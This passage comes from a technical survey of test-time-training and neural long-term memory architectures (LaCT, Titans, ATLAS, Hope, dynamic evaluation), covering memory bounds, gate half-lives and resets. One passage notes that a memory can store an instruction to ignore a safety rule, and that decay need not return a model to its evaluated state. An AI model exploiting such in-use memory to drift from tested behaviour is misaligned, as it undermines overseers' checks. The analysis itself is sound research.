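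| Method | Version of W used to compute gradients | Version of W used for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | After the previous token | After the current token |
| Mini-batches of 16 (TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP) | At the start of the mini-batch | After the current token |
| Large chunks (LaCT) | At the start of the chunk | At the start of the chunk |
| Large chunks with factors for each token (E²-TTT) | At the start of the chunk | At the start of the chunk |

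The side effect of mini-batches therefore becomes more likely with large chunks. A chunk of 4,096 tokens could easily contain both the assistant's original 03/04/2026 and the user's correction. Windowed attention processes them in order, but once both have left the window, W may hold a mixture of the two. E²-TTT can reduce the problem because a token's decay factor can shrink the updates from earlier tokens in the chunk, but it still computes both gradients from the same old W.

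Other work changes where the memory sits or what it learns to return. In LaCT, each layer has its own fast weights. The models by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, share one memory across all layers, so a deep layer can write something in one chunk that a shallow layer reads in the next. At 760 million parameters, sharing the memory raised the score on RULER, a set of long-context retrieval tests, by 2.1 points to 27.9% with the same total memory, and training ran up to 1.39 times as fast. However, nobody can inspect or clear one layer's memory separately. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps the inner loop but changes its target from the current token's value to the layer's hidden state at the next position. TTT-E2E trains some ordinary layers directly on the next-token loss.

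### Whether the inner loop memorises

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, report evidence from LaCT and an image model against the usual account of these layers, in which the inner loop stores key-value pairs and the query retrieves them. On that account, fitting the pairs more closely should improve performance. But when they gave trained models extra inner steps on each input, the inner loss fell and performance got worse. They also retrained LaCT from scratch with the inner gradient reversed, so that each update made the fit worse. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original's 16.43. Using keys in place of queries gave a perplexity of 16.18.

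Liu and colleagues explain these results by showing that a broad class of TTT layers, including LaCT, computes a form of linear attention on keys, values and queries that the inner model has transformed. Reversing the gradient only flips the sign of the transformed values, and the outer loop can learn to compensate. They used this view to simplify LaCT. Updating only the last layer of the inner network lowered perplexity to 15.93, while reducing LaCT all the way to plain linear attention raised it to 16.80. Some of the simplified versions can also process tokens in parallel, which made the TTT layer up to four times as fast.

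This is good evidence that the inner loss is a poor measure of what a model can later use. W may still hold information about the text, since linear attention is itself a memory. The term "linear attention" also covers updates that differ in an important way. With LaCT's loss, the transformed value is essentially v, so the update doesn't subtract what the memory already returns. The squared error makes the transformed value proportional to v − f(k), which does subtract it, and this correction helped DeltaNet replace old values. The language tests also measured perplexity on books, using models with an attention window, so they might not have revealed a loss of long-range recall.

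### Training the memory for later use

If fitting the current tokens more closely doesn't make a memory more useful, the outer loop has to train the memory to be useful. Next-token prediction provides only a weak training signal for this, because a model can predict most words from the last few sentences.

In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a text for several tokens from points where the model was unsure what came next. They used reinforcement learning to reward continuations whose internal representations resembled those of the real text. After this training, LaCT answered about 16.0% of RULER's questions on documents correctly, a small gain over the 14.7% it reached after ordinary training on the same kind of data. Hwang and colleagues also found that when fast-weight models generated text, their internal representations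 moved further from those of the real text than a transformer's did, perhaps because each error also goes into the memory. Training on the longer continuations reduced this divergence.

Kim and Kothari use a method they call delayed supervision, in which they ask the model directly about old facts. They generate stories with TextWorld, a simulator for text-based games that tracks where everything is. In one example, someone puts a key in a pantry and later moves it to a bedroom. The question comes after at least 16 other changes to the game world, and the correct answer is "bedroom". Half of the delayed questions concern facts that have changed and half concern facts that haven't, so the model can't do well by always keeping the first value it reads.

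For each question, the software makes a temporary copy of the model's state, adds the question and the answer to the copy, computes the loss on the answer, and discards the copy. The answer therefore never enters the memory used for the rest of the story. The gradient from that loss passes back through every memory write since the fact appeared.

The results for other architectures were mixed. Adding questions to the training stories raised the BABILong score of a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7, a recurrent model with a more general delta rule, from 22.6% to 27.2%. DeltaNet went from 21.2% to 22.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on questions also teaches a model to give a short answer and stop, which could account for part of the gains. In smaller tests of 50 examples each, at 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet improved from 8.0% to 22.4% at tracking the values of variables. It fell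 from 20.0% to 14.5% at retrieving several values for one key, possibly because rewarding a memory for keeping the latest value makes it worse at keeping several.

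## Titans and other neural long-term memories

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) introduced a family of models from Google Research that combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a neural memory, a small network that keeps training as the model reads. Like a TTT layer, the memory learns to return a token's value when given its key. Unlike a TTT layer, it has a gate for forgetting old material and keeps a running record of recent updates, so each gradient step depends on more than the tokens just read.

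### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz and colleagues start from the idea that people remember events that violate their expectations. They measure how surprising a token is by the gradient of the memory's error, which is large when the memory returns something far from the token's value. They call this momentary surprise. On its own, it would give the update of a TTT layer. Their concern is that the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory misses important information that comes next. They therefore add past surprise, a running total S of earlier updates:

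Sₜ = mₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − aₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here M stands for the weights of the memory network and ℓ for the squared error ‖M(k) − v‖². The layer computes the other three quantities from each token:

- η is the write strength, which multiplies the new gradient.
- m is the share of past surprise that remains. It can fall towards 0 when the subject changes and stay near 1 while the text continues on the same subject.
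- a is the forgetting gate, the share of the old memory that the layer removes. (In Gated DeltaNet, α was the share that it kept.)

In the language of ordinary training, S is momentum and the gate is weight decay.

Under these formulas, one correction keeps changing the memory as later tokens arrive. For example, the earlier linear memory returns (2, 0) for the key (1, 0). Suppose the value (0, 3) arrives under that key, with η = 1/4, m = 1/2, a = 0 and S starting at zero. The gradient is [4, 0; −6, 0], as before, so S becomes [−1, 0; 1.5, 0] and the key now returns (1, 1.5), halfway to the new value. Suppose the next two tokens have keys perpendicular to this one, and the memory already returns the right values for them. Their gradients are zero, but S still holds half of the first update at the first token and a quarter of it at the second, so the original key returns (0.5, 2.25) and then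 (0.25, 2.625).

The example also casts some doubt on the stated reason for using momentum. S carries the old gradient forward, which strengthens the association that caused the surprise. This does not directly make the memory store more of the tokens that follow, although the layer could learn during training to raise η for them.

S is a second piece of writable state. If a token sets a to 1, the old contents of M disappear, but M then equals S, which may still contain part of the earlier updates. Clearing everything also requires m to be zero.

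With a linear memory and no momentum, the rule is essentially Gated DeltaNet's. Behrouz and colleagues changed one component at a time to test what each contributes. The full memory module, without attention, scored 92.7% on a long-context test. The score fell to 87.1% without momentum, 85.6% without the forgetting gate, and 85.3% when a single matrix replaced the deeper network. Memories with more layers predicted text better at every length tested but trained more slowly.

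### Three ways to add the memory to attention

*Titans* describes three designs, which differ in where the memory sits relative to attention.

In "memory as a context" (MAC), the model splits the text into segments. It passes the queries for each new segment through the memory without updating it, places the results in front of the segment as extra tokens, and applies attention to both. In the date example, the user's correction could be too many segments back for attention to reach, but the model could still retrieve a trace of it from the memory and attend to that. The model then updates the memory using the output of attention, so attention also filters what the memory stores.

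"Memory as a gate" (MAG) runs the memory and sliding-window attention in parallel on the same input and combines their outputs with a learned gate. "Memory as a layer" (MAL) puts the memory first and feeds its output to sliding-window attention. MAL resembles the usual hybrid design, but Behrouz and colleagues think it makes less use of the two parts' complementary strengths.

Two of the names in the paper are misleading about how long a change lasts. "Long-term memory" refers to M, which is long-term compared with the attention window. It lets a model use something from much earlier in the same sequence, but not necessarily from last week's conversation. "Persistent memory" refers to learned vectors that the model places at the start of every input. These vectors are slow weights that stay fixed during inference, so they hold nothing about the user. The date correction would go into M.

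### Results from the developers

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. At the largest size, the memory module alone reached a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.2 for a TTT model and 25.2 for a transformer. With attention added, perplexity was 19.9 for MAC, 18.6 for MAG and 19.1 for MAL.

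*Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* states that all three of its designs beat existing hybrids, but its figures don't fully support this. A hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention had a slightly lower perplexity than MAC (19.88 against 19.93). It also averaged 51.4% on a set of common-sense and reading tests, which is above MAL's 50.9% but below the 52.5% of MAC and MAG.

The differences were much larger in needle-in-a-haystack tests. The table gives the share of trials in which each model found a number hidden in a long text.

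| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 36.6% | 4.4% |
| Mamba2 | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Titans memory alone | 99.8% | 80.2% |
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 98.1% | 96.4% |

The longer texts were about four times the training length, so Titans seems to handle texts much longer than those it was trained on. However, this comparison includes neither a transformer nor Gated DeltaNet, the strongest of the earlier fast-weight models on this kind of test.

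The best-known claim is that Titans scales to more than 2 million tokens with higher accuracy than the baselines. The evidence comes from the BABILong benchmark, where a small, fine-tuned MAC model outperformed GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-70B. It also beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 70 times its size, that could retrieve passages from the text. The comparison was uneven because the paper describes only the small models as fine-tuned for the task, and the large models are now several generations old. But Behrouz and colleagues report that MAC also beat GPT-4 in a separate few-shot comparison, in which the models see only a few examples of the task.

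### An independent reimplementation

Google had not released code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tried to rebuild it from the paper's description and found several gaps. The original paper doesn't make clear whether the model should predict from every chunk or only the last one, or how to get back to the original chunk size after adding the memory and persistent tokens. It also doesn't specify whether MAC blocks can be stacked, how many attention heads and layers the model has, or how it encodes token positions. A more basic gap is that the original experiments don't separate the benefit of updating the memory during inference from that of the rest of the architecture.

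Di Nepi and colleagues tested Titans on three tasks, using plausible versions of the missing details. The first task was to fill in hidden words in 128-token news articles, which Titans read in chunks of 32 tokens. A standard transformer got 5.58% of the words right, Titans 5.51%, and Titans without its neural memory 5.23%. Removing the persistent tokens made almost no difference.

The second task was recommending films. Each recommendation scored 1 divided by the rank of the correct film, so second place scored 0.5, and these scores were averaged. Titans scored 0.437 with its memory and 0.342 with attention only, but an established recommendation model scored 0.445. In both tasks, the memory recovered most of the performance the model lost by reading in chunks. Larger chunks improved the results but required more computation.

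The third task Di Nepi and colleagues tested was time-series forecasting, on one of the original paper's datasets. The memory alone had a squared error of 0.487, against 0.493 for iTransformer, a transformer designed for forecasting. In the original paper, the same two models had errors of 0.420 and 0.454. The memory still had the lower error, but by a much smaller margin, and Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that their version needs more tuning.

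They then tested learning during use more directly by freezing the rest of the network and training only the memory on its key-value loss. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly declined. One explanation they offer is that the frozen layers keep producing the same keys and values, and have not learned to use a memory that has changed so much from its original state. This fits the evidence from LaCT that a lower inner loss need not make a memory more useful. It also suggests that letting a Titans memory keep updating would not, by itself, make the model steadily better at its task.

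The reimplementation supports the claim that the neural memory helps, but it can't settle the claim about 2 million tokens because its longest sequences had only 512 tokens and its models were small, with low accuracy throughout.

### Other losses and wider windows: MIRAS and ATLAS

The Google group went on to vary the inner loss, the optimiser and the memory's structure. According to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the group's MIRAS framework describes any sequence model as a memory with three design choices: its architecture, its inner loss and the algorithm that minimises the loss.

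The framework also suggests new combinations. One MIRAS model, Moneta, raises the error to a chosen power, p, instead of always squaring it. The choice of p affects how much a single unusual token can alter the memory. If one token's error is ten times another's, its gradient is ten times as large with p = 2, a hundred times as large with p = 3, and no larger with p = 1. Behrouz and colleagues report that changing the power made the memory more robust on long texts than it was with the delta rule.

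Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, address the problem that most of these memories fit one token at a time. Their Omega rule instead minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the last c tokens:

ℓ(M) = Σ γᵢ ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖²

The Omega rule could help with the interference described earlier, where a new write changed the value the memory returned for an older key. The delta rule would leave that error in place until a similar key arrived. With the Omega rule, the older pair still counts towards the loss while it remains in the window, so the next update partly corrects the error.

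ATLAS also expands each key with products of its entries, which gives the memory more dimensions to keep associations apart, and updates the memory with Muon, the optimiser that worked best in LaCT. Behrouz and colleagues report more than 80% accuracy on BABILong at 10 million tokens, an improvement on Titans.

### Memories that update at different speeds: Nested Learning and Hope

In all these designs, the memory changes often while the ordinary feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, stay fixed. *Nested Learning* treats these as two extremes on a scale of update frequency. On this view, pre-training is the slowest level of learning, which developers choose to stop at release.

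Behrouz and colleagues propose a continuum memory system to fill in the middle of the scale. It replaces a single feedforward block with a chain of blocks, each with its own chunk size. As in LaCT, each block updates its weights once per chunk. For language models, the updates come from the error in predicting the next token, not from matching keys to values.

The following table shows what this would mean for three blocks with chunk sizes chosen for illustration.

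| Chunk size | Updates in a 1,000-token conversation | Updates in a 100,000-token document |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 | 6,250 |
| 256 | 3 | 390 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 24 |

The date correction would reach the first block almost immediately and the third only if the conversation went on long enough. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the slower blocks protect against forgetting, since they may retain what a fast block has overwritten. Knowledge could also return to the fast block through its starting weights, which a slower level learns. In one version of the design, however, the slowest level learns all the starting weights, so knowledge could not return this way if that level stopped training at release.

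The full architecture, Hope, places a modified Titans memory in front of such a chain. In the original Titans, slow weights compute the keys, the values, the write strength and the forgetting gate. Hope computes each of these with a small network that also changes during inference, and only the projection that produces queries stays fixed. These networks also generate their own training targets. The input can therefore change both what the model remembers and how it later writes and forgets. Restoring Hope to an earlier state would require restoring all of these networks as well as the main memory.

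Developers can also convert an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models, let their feedforward blocks update at different frequencies, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They tested whether the models could learn new categories in stages, using customer queries with up to 150 possible intents and Wikipedia summaries on 70 topics. The converted models were more accurate than the same Llama models given equal extra training and using ordinary in-context learning. They also beat two established methods for learning new tasks without losing old ones.

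### Whether anything carries over between sequences

Designs with blocks that update rarely give developers a reason to save state between sessions. A chatbot would gain little from the slowest block in the table if every short conversation started from the same weights. Updating rarely doesn't guarantee that a block's changes last, however, since the software can reset a slow block as easily as a fast one.

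The published experiments provide little evidence that these models have carried memory from one sequence to another. *Titans* does not specify what happens to M or S when a sequence ends. Its needle and BABILong tests put the facts and the question in the same text, so a model could pass them all even if its memory were reset before each text. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues say that typically nothing the memory has learned carries over to a new, independent context "once the memory is cleared". For this reason, they prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training".

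*Nested Learning* makes the same point about test-time training and memorisation in general. It also groups MIRAS with Titans, ATLAS and TTT as designs whose memory begins from a learned starting state. This suggests that MIRAS models also start each sequence afresh, but the description is general and doesn't cover how each experiment handled the end of a sequence.

Whether Hope's updated weights carry over between separate sequences depends on the version. In the fully nested version, each level returns to its starting weights at the end of its own context, which may be much longer for a slow level than for a fast one. The tests with new categories don't establish that any level's updates carried over, because a model could do well on them either by saving its updated weights from one sequence to the next or by reading all the examples in a single long sequence.

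*Nested Learning* describes this kind of learning as lost "once the current context is removed", which holds only if the memory is reset too. In a transformer, dropping the user's correction from the context and recomputing the cache removes its effect. In Titans, the correction has already changed M, and deleting the words doesn't undo that change. The software has to restore M and S as a separate step.

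## What forgetting gates and decay do and do not bound

At each token, a forgetting gate shrinks what the memory already holds, which removes old content without anyone having to restore M. The user's date correction should therefore fade over the rest of the session, and a long run of updates should not be able to push the memory arbitrarily far. Together, these properties would help with safety by limiting how much a model can change in use and how long the changes last. But they depend on assumptions that learned gates don't always meet.

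### The bound and the half-life

The norm of a matrix, ‖M‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures the matrix's overall size. To bound it for the Titans update, we need three assumptions:

- Every forgetting gate value is at least a, which is above 0.
- Every momentum value is at most m, which is below 1.
- Every new gradient step, η∇ℓ, has a norm of at most G.

The running total S starts at zero. At each token it keeps at most a share m of its previous value and gains at most G, so

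‖Sₜ‖ ≤ G(1 + m + m² + …) = G/(1 − m)

The memory keeps at most a share 1 − a of its previous value and then adds S:

‖Mₜ‖ ≤ (1 − a)‖Mₜ₋₁‖ + G/(1 − m)

Applying this inequality repeatedly, back to the first token, produces a second geometric series, which adds up to at most 1/a:

‖Mₜ‖ ≤ (1 − a)ᵗ‖M₀‖ + G/(a(1 − m))

The first term is what remains of the starting state, and the second bounds what the memory has accumulated since. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for a gated recurrent cell. If the cell retains at most a share ρ of its state at each step and each new input is at most V, a state that starts within V/(1 − ρ) stays within it.

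With a = 0.01, m = 0.9 and G = 0.001, the accumulated term stays below 1.0 however long the text is. Without decay, the memory could gain 0.01 at every token, so it could reach about 100 after 10,000 tokens and still be growing.

The gate also determines how quickly a stored item fades. If 99% of it survives each token (a = 0.01), half is left after about 69 tokens. With a = 0.0001, the half-life is about 6,900 tokens, but the limit on the accumulated term rises from 1 to 100. Under this formula, lengthening the half-life always raises the limit by about the same factor.

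Momentum delays the fading. With the first set of numbers, a single write grows for about 24 tokens, to nearly eight times its initial size, before it starts to shrink. The half-life of 69 tokens describes only the shrinking.

### What learned gates do

The forgetting gate a in Titans depends on the input and can come arbitrarily close to 0, which Behrouz and colleagues describe as a way to update the memory without affecting what it already holds. The momentum value m can similarly approach 1. The design therefore guarantees no minimum for a above 0 and no maximum for m below 1, and a text that kept the gate near 0 for 10,000 tokens would bring back the limit of 100.

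Some developers have instead added safeguards against forgetting too much. HGRN, the gated network from *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023), sets a minimum on how much a layer retains but not on how much it forgets. E²-TTT encourages retention close to 100%. According to *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, the worst-case weight on one token's gradient then grows with the length of the chunk, reaching 5.12 for a chunk of 512 tokens. An engineer could force every gate to forget at least 1% per token, but then practically nothing would survive 10,000 tokens, so the layer could not serve as long-term memory.

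*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) examines what the gates learn to do in a small reinforcement-learning model with a Titans memory. The model learns from recorded episodes of the X-Maze task, where it receives a list of up to ten digits, waits, and then must repeat them in order. Attention covers only five time steps, so the digits have to pass through the memory, which updates once per five-step chunk.

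In a successful run with a wait of 100 steps, the forgetting gate stayed at about 0.3. At that rate, only 0.056% of a write from the first chunk would remain 21 chunks later, when the model has to use it. The model still got the digits right, apparently because of momentum. In every successful run with momentum, exactly one of the memory's heads kept its momentum value at around 0.95, so S kept feeding the early gradients back into M. If both values stayed constant and no later write interfered, a write from the first chunk would still contribute about 1.3 times its original size after 21 chunks. Estimating the half-life from the forgetting gate alone would greatly underestimate it here, because content lasts as long as the slower of M and S takes to fade.

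When Waide and Lieck removed momentum, no model learned the task in the usual training time. Two models succeeded after longer training on waits of about 50 steps, and both had learned a much lower forgetting gate of about 0.05. A gate of 0.05 retains 95% per chunk, as does a momentum value of 0.95, so the versions with and without momentum both had a half-life of 13 or 14 chunks.

Both versions also got worse in much the same way when waits were longer than those in training. Waide and Lieck conclude that the forgetting gate isn't what limits the memory's range. They suspect that later updates gradually corrupt the old content, which can make it unusable well before the gate has erased it. This is a toy task, and only two runs without momentum succeeded, so the gate values may not carry over to other models.

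There seem to be no published measurements of these gates for a Titans-type memory in a language model. The closest evidence comes from language models with simpler memories. In *FlashQLA*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the Gated DeltaNet gates in two Qwen3.8 models so that they could skip computation on content that had already faded. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, they calculated how long the gates alone take to reduce old content to about 0.005% of its strength. This took fewer than 8,000 tokens in 66.9% of the heads in the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7% of the heads in the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The other heads kept content for longer, and the times varied with the input.

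Heads with the same design can also learn very different decay rates. In the 130-million-parameter model from *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), stored information faded to about 37% of its original strength within three tokens in six of the 15 memory heads, but took 322 tokens in the slowest.

Some gates barely forget. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted how much of the first token's contribution was retained by eight heads from one layer of a Mamba2 model with 370 million parameters. Three of the heads retained more than 99.7% after 8,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. The model almost always found a passkey in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was recent. The numbers in some heads' states also grew sharply once the text exceeded the training length.

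Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the state, which could hold everything in a training text, so the model never had to learn to forget. In a separate training run on short texts, the model became less able to forget as training went on. They reduced the damage on long texts without retraining by multiplying every retention factor by 0.9999 and weakening the writes, but this made performance on short texts somewhat worse. The multiplier amounts to a minimum forgetting rate of 0.0001, the second value of a in the calculation above.

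The table converts these measurements to half-lives, assuming that each gate forgets at a constant rate.

| Model and heads | Measurement | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN, top layer | Median retention of 0.98 per token | About 34 tokens |
| Single-layer model, slowest head | 37% left after 322 tokens | About 220 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 66.9% of heads | 0.005% left in under 8,000 tokens | Under 600 tokens |
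| Mamba2, three of eight heads in one layer | Over 99.7% left after 8,000 tokens | Over 1.8 million tokens |

The training task matters too. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) examined single-layer models trained only to copy text. Gated DeltaNet learned to forget so little that fixing its retention at 100% made practically no difference. In such a model the minimum a is effectively zero, so the bound gives no useful limit.

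### Writes that grow with the memory

The third assumption, that every gradient step stays below G, is also doubtful. The gradient for a linear memory contains M itself, so a larger memory can produce a larger step. Suppose that η = 1/2, a = 0.01, there is no momentum, and the memory repeatedly receives a key of length two, as in the earlier overshoot example, with a value of zero. Each step multiplies the memory's output for this key by about −3. After ten steps, the output is about 61,000 times its original size, and the 1% decay has made almost no difference.

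Titans and Gated DeltaNet avoid this case by scaling their keys to length one. In Gated DeltaNet, where the write strength is also at most 1, the correction can then only shrink old content, so the bound requires only a cap on the size of the new values. Developers can also enforce the assumption by clipping every step to a norm of G. LaCT is stricter because it rescales its weights to a fixed norm after each update.

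A small change can remove this protection. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor, gives each dimension of the key its own erase strength. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layer therefore looks up old content along one direction and removes it along a slightly different one, so erasing can make the memory larger. The paper constructs a case with two alternating keys in which the memory grows without limit after a single write, even though the gate removes 1% at every token. With these keys and gates, a column of the memory that starts as (1, −1) becomes about (1.15, −0.91) after one token and (1.03, −1.12) after the next. Its norm has grown by 7.5%, although the layer has written nothing new. From the starting point the paper chooses, the norm doubles about every 19 tokens.

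Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in real training runs. They trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of roughly 65,000 tokens, and three of eight pretraining runs broke down numerically. They replayed one failure, letting the model write for the first 64 tokens and setting all later writes to zero. The memory in Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, while the memories in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention decayed. Another run finished with a finite loss even though a memory entry had exceeded 10³⁶, so watching the loss would not have revealed the problem.

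They remedy this by making the two directions the same again. With this change, and a limit on extra writes when decay is weak, the norm after T tokens is at most √(3T/2) times the size of the largest value. That is 122 times after 10,000 tokens and 1,225 times after a million. Unlike the bound derived above, this one keeps rising, but it holds even when the gates erase almost nothing.

### Small changes and returning content

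Even where the bound holds, it limits the size of the memory, not the model's behaviour. A single association between a unit-length key and a unit-length value has a norm of 1. A memory just within the limit of 1.0 in the first calculation can therefore store "day first", or an instruction to ignore a safety rule, at almost full strength.

A much smaller change is enough when two outputs are nearly tied. Suppose the assistant is writing a date and scores "03" at 2.00 and "04" at 1.99. If it always picks the higher score, raising the score for "04" by 0.02 makes it write "04" first, which swaps the day and the month. Everything it writes afterwards builds on the changed text.

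The half-life also describes the decay of only a single write, but the same content can enter the memory again as input. After the correction, the assistant writes 04/03/2026, and the memory processes that output like any other text. If a date like this added an equally strong trace every 69 tokens, an additive memory would hold between one and two times the original amount for as long as the conversation continued. Mistakes can return in the same way, as the results from Hwang and colleagues suggested.

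Decay in M also doesn't affect copies of the correction in an attention cache or a saved note. If the surrounding software loads the note a week later, the correction will enter a fresh memory at full strength.

### Decay toward zero and decay toward a reference

The forgetting gate in Titans shrinks everything in M, including the learned starting state M₀. With a = 0.01, half of M₀ is gone after 69 tokens, and only about 0.004% is left after 1,000. Losing the starting state doesn't matter in Gated DeltaNet, because its memory starts at zero and decays back to zero. A Titans model has learned to work with a faded M₀ by training on long texts, but forgetting does not return its memory to the state it was in when evaluation began.

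To pull the memory back to a chosen reference version R, the update needs a different decay term:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − a(Mₜ₋₁ − R) + Sₜ

Subtracting R from both sides gives

Mₜ − R = (1 − a)(Mₜ₋₁ − R) + Sₜ

This has the same form as the original update, with M − R in place of M, so the same bound applies to the memory's distance from R. With the first set of numbers, a memory that starts at R stays within 1.0 of it. Under decay toward zero, the memory's distance from M₀ can approach ‖M₀‖ + 1.0.

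For example, suppose a = 0.01 and one weight was 2.0 when evaluators tested the model. A burst of input then pushes it to 3.0, and the writes stop. If the weight decays toward a reference of 2.0, it falls to 2.5 after 69 tokens and eventually returns to 2.0. If it decays toward zero, it passes 2.0 after about 40 tokens, reaches 1.5 after 69, and keeps falling.

Dynamic evaluation, an older method that updates a language model's weights as it reads, has a decay term of this kind, which pulls the weights toward their trained values. But new writes can offset this pull. If the input keeps pushing the memory by 0.01 per token in the same direction, the memory can stay 1.0 away from R indefinitely. Decay also pulls the model back toward the version evaluators tested only if R is that version.

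## Updating a model's own weights at inference

Dynamic evaluation keeps training a model's ordinary weights on the text the model is reading. Unlike the designs described so far, it needs no purpose-built memory, so anyone with access to the weights can apply it to a finished model.

### Dynamic evaluation

Mikolov and colleagues proposed the method for neural language models in 2010, and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, were the first to study it in depth. It works as follows:

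1. The model predicts each word of a short segment, using its current weights.
2. The software computes the loss on that segment and records it as the model's score.
3. It takes a gradient step on the same loss.
4. The model goes on to the next segment with the new weights.

The score always comes before the update, so the model gets no credit for predicting words it has already trained on. Mikolov's version took a step after every word. Krause and colleagues used segments of five words and added the pull-back term:

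θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(sᵢ) + λ(θ₀ − θᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the current segment, θ₀ are the trained weights, and λ is the fraction of the gap to θ₀ that closes at each step. The λ term was meant to improve prediction, not safety. Recent text is usually the best guide to what comes next, so older adaptations should fade.

The table shows what each change did for a small recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles.

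| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 85.6 |
| One step per word | 76.2 |
| One step per five words | 75.6 |
| The same, with the pull toward the trained weights | 74.8 |
| The same, with a separate step size for each weight | 72.2 |
| The same, with a separate pull for each weight | 71.7 |

Most of the gain came from updating the weights at all, and the pull-back term added less than one point. A stronger network went from 57.7 to 51.1 on the same articles and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. WikiText-2 keeps related articles in order, so updates made on one article could help with the next. These were the best published results at the time, but the networks had only 20 to 50 million parameters.

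Krause and colleagues also kept the trained weights fixed and updated only a small extra matrix that starts at zero. In a test of character prediction, updating a matrix of 250,000 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from updating all 46 million parameters. Resetting the matrix to zero restores the original network exactly, as removing a LoRA adapter does.

In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) tested the method on transformers of up to 1 billion parameters. They joined 100 books into one sequence of 11.8 million tokens and measured the loss in nats per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity). With fixed weights, the loss was 2.26. Updating the weights continuously through all the books lowered it to 2.23. Updating them within each book but restoring the original weights at the start of the next lowered it to 2.20, twice the reduction.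 At the start of a new book, the continuously updated model often did worse than the original because it had specialised in the earlier books.

This is a reason to reset on grounds of performance alone, but it depends on the documents being largely unrelated. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used dynamic evaluation on a stream of documents to keep a model up to date with new information, and a reset would have discarded what the model had learned.

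Rannen-Triki and colleagues describe the updated weights as a form of memory that competes with context for compute. When the books were unfamiliar to the model, updating with a 512-token window gave better results for the compute used than a 2,048-token window. After the model had trained on similar books, the longer window gave better results for the compute used. They expect weights to be good at storing style and topic, and context to be good at storing details.

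Newer evidence supports this division. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) applied dynamic evaluation to recent open models, taking one gradient step per 128 tokens on some of the weights in the last quarter of the network and restoring the original weights before each document. Over 98 books, the loss of Qwen3-1.7B, a standard transformer, fell by about 7%. It fell on every book, although the updated weights changed by only about 0.2%. On 20 of the books, giving the frozen model 32,000 tokens of context instead of 2,000 barely changed its loss (3.091 against 3.093), while updating the weights with the 2,000-token context lowered it to 2.922.

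None of this helped the model look things up. When Saka cut the documents in eight benchmarks down to the attention window, accuracy fell by 6 to 50 points, and first updating the weights on the whole document recovered none of the loss. After training on specific facts, the model recalled 30% of them in a chat, compared with 80% when they were in its context, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 36 to 38 points. Dynamic evaluation might help our assistant write like the British document it is reading, but it looks like a poor way to store the user's instruction about dates.

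Hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers gained less than 1%. Saka attributes this to their fast weights already adapting to the document, which leaves little for a further gradient step to add. That fits the link between the delta rule and gradient descent, but the standard and hybrid models come from different Qwen releases, so other differences between them could also affect the comparison.

### TTT-E2E: preparing the network for its updates

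Dynamic evaluation changes a network whose training never prepared it for being changed. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, address this with an outer loop like the one that trains TTT layers. Their method, TTT-E2E, treats each training sequence as if it were a test. It starts from weights W₀, takes next-token gradient steps that turn them into W₁, W₂ and so on, and averages the losses along the way:

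L(W₀) = [ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₁) + … + ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)] / t

The outer loop then adjusts W₀ to lower this average. Ordinary training would use W₀ in every term, as if the weights stayed fixed.

In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed the attention layers from a transformer, so that its only memory of earlier tokens came from weight updates. Updating the weights at inference barely helped after ordinary training, but after the new training the model predicted sequences of 128 tokens almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

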